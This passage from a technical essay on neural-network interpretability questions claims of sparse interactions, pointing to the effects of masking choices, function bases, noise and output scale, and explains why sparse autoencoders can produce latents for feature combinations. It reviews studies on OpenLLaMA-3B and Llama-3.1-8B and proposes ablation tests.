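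The limit weakens further when dividends of the same order have different signs and partly cancel, because the theorem divides the limit by η, the ratio of the size of their total to the sum of their absolute values. By-products of the kind found in random layers would be positive and negative about equally often. For the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 words, η would typically be about 1/707, making the limit about 700 times weaker. The theorem is therefore least informative about the interactions that the by-product view predicts.

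The counts for ten words also don't show how the number of salient interactions grows with the length of the text. Thirty out of 1,024 could mean that there are always a few dozen, or that about 3% of all combinations are salient, which would give about 31,000 for 20 words. Kang and colleagues' results on longer texts favour a few dozen for the interactions that explain most of the variance.

### How masks, bases and scales change the count

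Li and Zhang ask whether a dividend could be just a mathematical transformation of the output. They cite evidence that the same salient interactions recur across inputs and across networks trained for the same task. Real interactions should recur in this way, but so would artefacts of a masking method that treats all inputs alike.

The choice of mask can greatly change the number of interactions, even for the same function and input. Suppose the output is the product of ten numbers, each equal to 1 on the input being explained. If masking replaces a number with 0, the dividend of all ten is 1 and every other dividend is 0, so there is one interaction. If masking replaces a number with 1/2, the dividend of every set is (1/2)^10, so there are 1,013 interactions of equal size.

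Li and Zhang masked a value in tables and some image sets by replacing it with its average over the dataset. They used zero for handwritten digits and the centre of the object for sets of points in space. Kang and colleagues masked text with a token for an unknown word and images by blurring patches. Ren and colleagues cite work from their group that uses sparsity to choose the mask values. If researchers choose masks that make interactions sparse, the sparsity they find is partly a result of that choice.

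The count also depends on which functions a researcher uses to describe the output. The table shows how many of these functions, not counting a constant, are needed to describe each of three outputs that depend on ten words.

| Output | ANDs | ORs | Parities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of ten words | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| OR of ten words | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| XOR of ten words | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |

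Dividends describe the output as a sum of ANDs, so their count is small only for functions made of a few ANDs, or of ANDs that each combine only a few words. Ren and colleagues list parity and high-order ORs among the cases where interactions are not sparse. They argue that parity is not a typical classification task, and that a high-order OR can be treated as a single concept. For example, one such OR recognizes sky from any of many blue patches.

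More recent work from this line of research splits the output into one part described by ANDs and another described by ORs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) looks for the sparsest such description. This is a reasonable way to summarize a model's behaviour, but because there are about twice as many functions as outputs, some descriptions will be shorter than others for purely mathematical reasons. The result is the length of the shortest description that uses a chosen set of functions, and adding parities to that set could shorten it further.

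Noise makes high-order dividends unreliable too. A dividend of order r combines 2^r outputs, so if each output has independent noise of standard deviation σ, the dividend has noise of standard deviation 2^(r/2) σ. For ten words that is 32σ, so a large ten-word dividend could be noise. Kang and colleagues say this amplification made an earlier method based on dividends fail in practice. Ren and colleagues recommend removing small noise from the outputs before computing dividends, which makes the interactions sparser.

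Whether features interact depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose the log-odds of an answer start at −4 and two words each add 2. The words don't interact on this scale because their effects simply add. But the probability of the answer is 1.8% with neither word, 11.9% with either one and 50% with both, which is 28 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects would give. Ren and colleagues use log-odds and Kang and colleagues use similar scores, so their counts avoid this problem. A count based on probabilities, or on whether the answer is correct, would include interactions that arise only when scores are converted to probabilities or answers.

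*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that networks encode sparse interactions, and treats sparsity as a guarantee that explanations based on those interactions are faithful. But the theorem holds only under certain conditions, so it gives no such guarantee for a model and masking method that nobody has checked against them.

### Why a sparse autoencoder may list combinations

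Interactions between words in the output don't reveal which features the network represents internally. To find those features without naming them in advance, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The weights are called latents, and most of them are zero for any given input. A common training loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents, which are never negative. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents smaller.

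This penalty can favour combinations even when the network represents only the parts. Suppose "red" and "triangle" have directions u and v, which are perpendicular unit vectors, so a red triangle has the activation vector u + v. A dictionary with separate directions for the parts reconstructs this vector exactly using two latents, each with value 1, for a total penalty of 2. A dictionary with the direction (u + v)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, using a single latent with value √2, for a penalty of about 1.41, or 29% less.

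The activation vector in this example is a sum of two parts, with no interaction between them. The dictionary still has a latent that is active for red triangles and could be labelled "red AND triangle", so finding such a latent is not evidence that the network has computed the AND.

Combining latents reduces the penalty more when there are more parts. For r perpendicular parts of length 1, the penalty is r with separate latents and √r with one combined latent. For the objects with five attributes and ten values each, 50 latents can describe every object with a penalty of 5 per object. Reducing the penalty to √5, or about 2.24, requires 100,000 latents, one for each object. When an autoencoder limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their sum, training similarly favors combined latents, because one active latent replaces five.

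A small dictionary has to use separate latents for the basic features because it doesn't have room for all their combinations. A larger one can add latents for the most common combinations. If red triangles make up 5% of inputs, adding a latent for them to the separate ones for red and triangle reduces the average penalty by 0.05 × (2 − √2), or about 0.03. If ten of 1,000 basic features are true on each input, a dictionary with one latent for every possible set of ten would have 2.6 × 10^23 latents, and its penalty would be lower than with separate latents. The penalty can therefore keep falling as the dictionary grows past the number of features the network represents, so researchers can't estimate that number from the size of a dictionary that reconstructs activations well.

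Shi and colleagues describe a related problem in which an autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents. They also cite experiments in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from random starting values. A good score is therefore weak evidence that each latent corresponds to one whole feature of the network.

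A better check is to apply the two-feature interaction test to the average activations for red triangles, other red objects, other triangles, and objects that are neither. If the result is zero, the combined latent only summarizes two separate features. If the result has a component outside the plane of u and v, the network has computed something that the separate features don't contain.

### Adding interactions to the dictionary

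A dictionary can include terms that multiply latents together instead of giving every combination its own latent. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained such a dictionary on activations from the middle of OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model. Claflin started with a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 latents and added a second network that used the latents to predict what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

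There are about 1.25 billion pairs of latents, too many to give each its own set of weights. Claflin therefore gave each latent a list of 300 numbers and calculated each pair's interaction from the products of their numbers. For two latents f and g with numbers v and w, the identity

[(vf + wg)² − (vf)² − (wg)²]/2 = vwfg

lets the network add up all the products without listing the pairs. It also has a linear part that uses the latents one at a time.

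The correction reduced the reconstruction error by 23%. The linear part accounted for 95.5% of this reduction and the products for 4.5%, or about 1% of the original error. In a second version, Claflin trained the whole system together, which reduced the error by 41% compared with an ordinary autoencoder. Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its predictions changed. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6% and both together by 51.9%.

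Claflin emphasizes that the products achieved 16.5% of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters, but that figure is for the products alone. Adding them to the linear part gains only one percentage point, and Claflin acknowledges that the two overlap heavily. The activations could still contain many interactions, because some of the 50,000 latents may already stand for combinations, and the products can only capture what those latents leave out.

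Claflin also tested whether the products affect the model's output. The test texts fell into four groups, each formal or informal and emotional or neutral. Claflin chose the latent whose activity differed most across the groups, out of 7,500 in a second autoencoder trained on the product part. Setting this latent to −4, 0 or 4 times a reference value changed the scores of four lists of words, such as formal and emotional ("profoundly") or informal and neutral ("yeah"). The changes showed an interaction between formality and emotion, meaning that they were not the sum of a separate effect of each. The interaction was statistically significant at all three settings (p = 0.027, 0.026 and 0.040).

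Similar p-values at all three settings are not a problem in themselves. If an interaction effect is proportional to the size of the change in the latent's value, the differences between lists and the variation within them grow together, so the p-value stays similar. If the latent's normal value is 1, the settings change it by −5, −1 and +3, and the reported interaction effects of 0.0007, 0.0001 and 0.0004 are roughly proportional to the size of these changes.

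But the test compares lists of output words. A latent that raises the scores of "totally" and "literally" but doesn't affect the other lists would produce the same kind of interaction, even if the network had never combined formality with emotion. Claflin's controls, another latent and the linear part, showed no interaction, so not every change in the dictionary produces the effect. The evidence would be stronger if removing the latent made the model respond to formality and emotion in the input separately, without damaging its response to either.

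### Matching outputs to what happens inside

Butler and colleagues applied the masking method to internal components. They switched off random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on 120 history questions. For 96 heads in three layers, they used 5,000 random sets, which took about two and a half hours on one processor. When they considered interactions in choosing which heads to remove, the reduced models answered more held-out questions correctly than when they considered only the heads' individual effects. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, also accounted for more of the variance in deeper layers. This is direct evidence that interactions between components matter, but a head is not a feature, so the result doesn't show which features the model combines.

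Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence with the removal test proposed earlier for three-way terms. For "never" and "fails", they would compute the same alternating sum they used for the outputs, but on the activation vectors at one layer. They would then subtract the resulting vector from the full text's activations and check whether the interaction disappears from the output.

If the output loses the whole interaction, the network has computed it by that layer and uses it. If nothing changes, either the vector is a by-product or later layers compute the interaction again from the parts. Repeating the test at each layer would separate these two cases, because the interaction would begin to affect the output at some later layer only if it is computed again.

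For a text with ten maskable words, 1,024 runs give the dividends of all 1,013 interactions and the corresponding vectors at every layer. Researchers could then count the interactions that are measurable in the activations, those that affect the output, and those that meet both conditions. Where a sparse autoencoder has a latent for a combination, they could check whether removing that latent has the same effect as removing the interaction's vector.

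Researchers should repeat the count with several kinds of masks, including deleted words, unknown-word tokens and plausible replacements, and keep only the interactions that appear with all of them. They should also report how many ANDs, ORs and parities are needed to explain a fixed share of the output, since a relative threshold such as 5% depends on the size of the largest effect. Extending the test from ten-word inputs to twelve and fourteen words would take 4,096 and 16,384 runs. If the number of interactions that affect the output stayed near a few dozen, that would support the claim of sparsity. If it quadrupled with every two added words, it would be growing as fast as 2^N, even if only a few percent of combinations mattered at each length.
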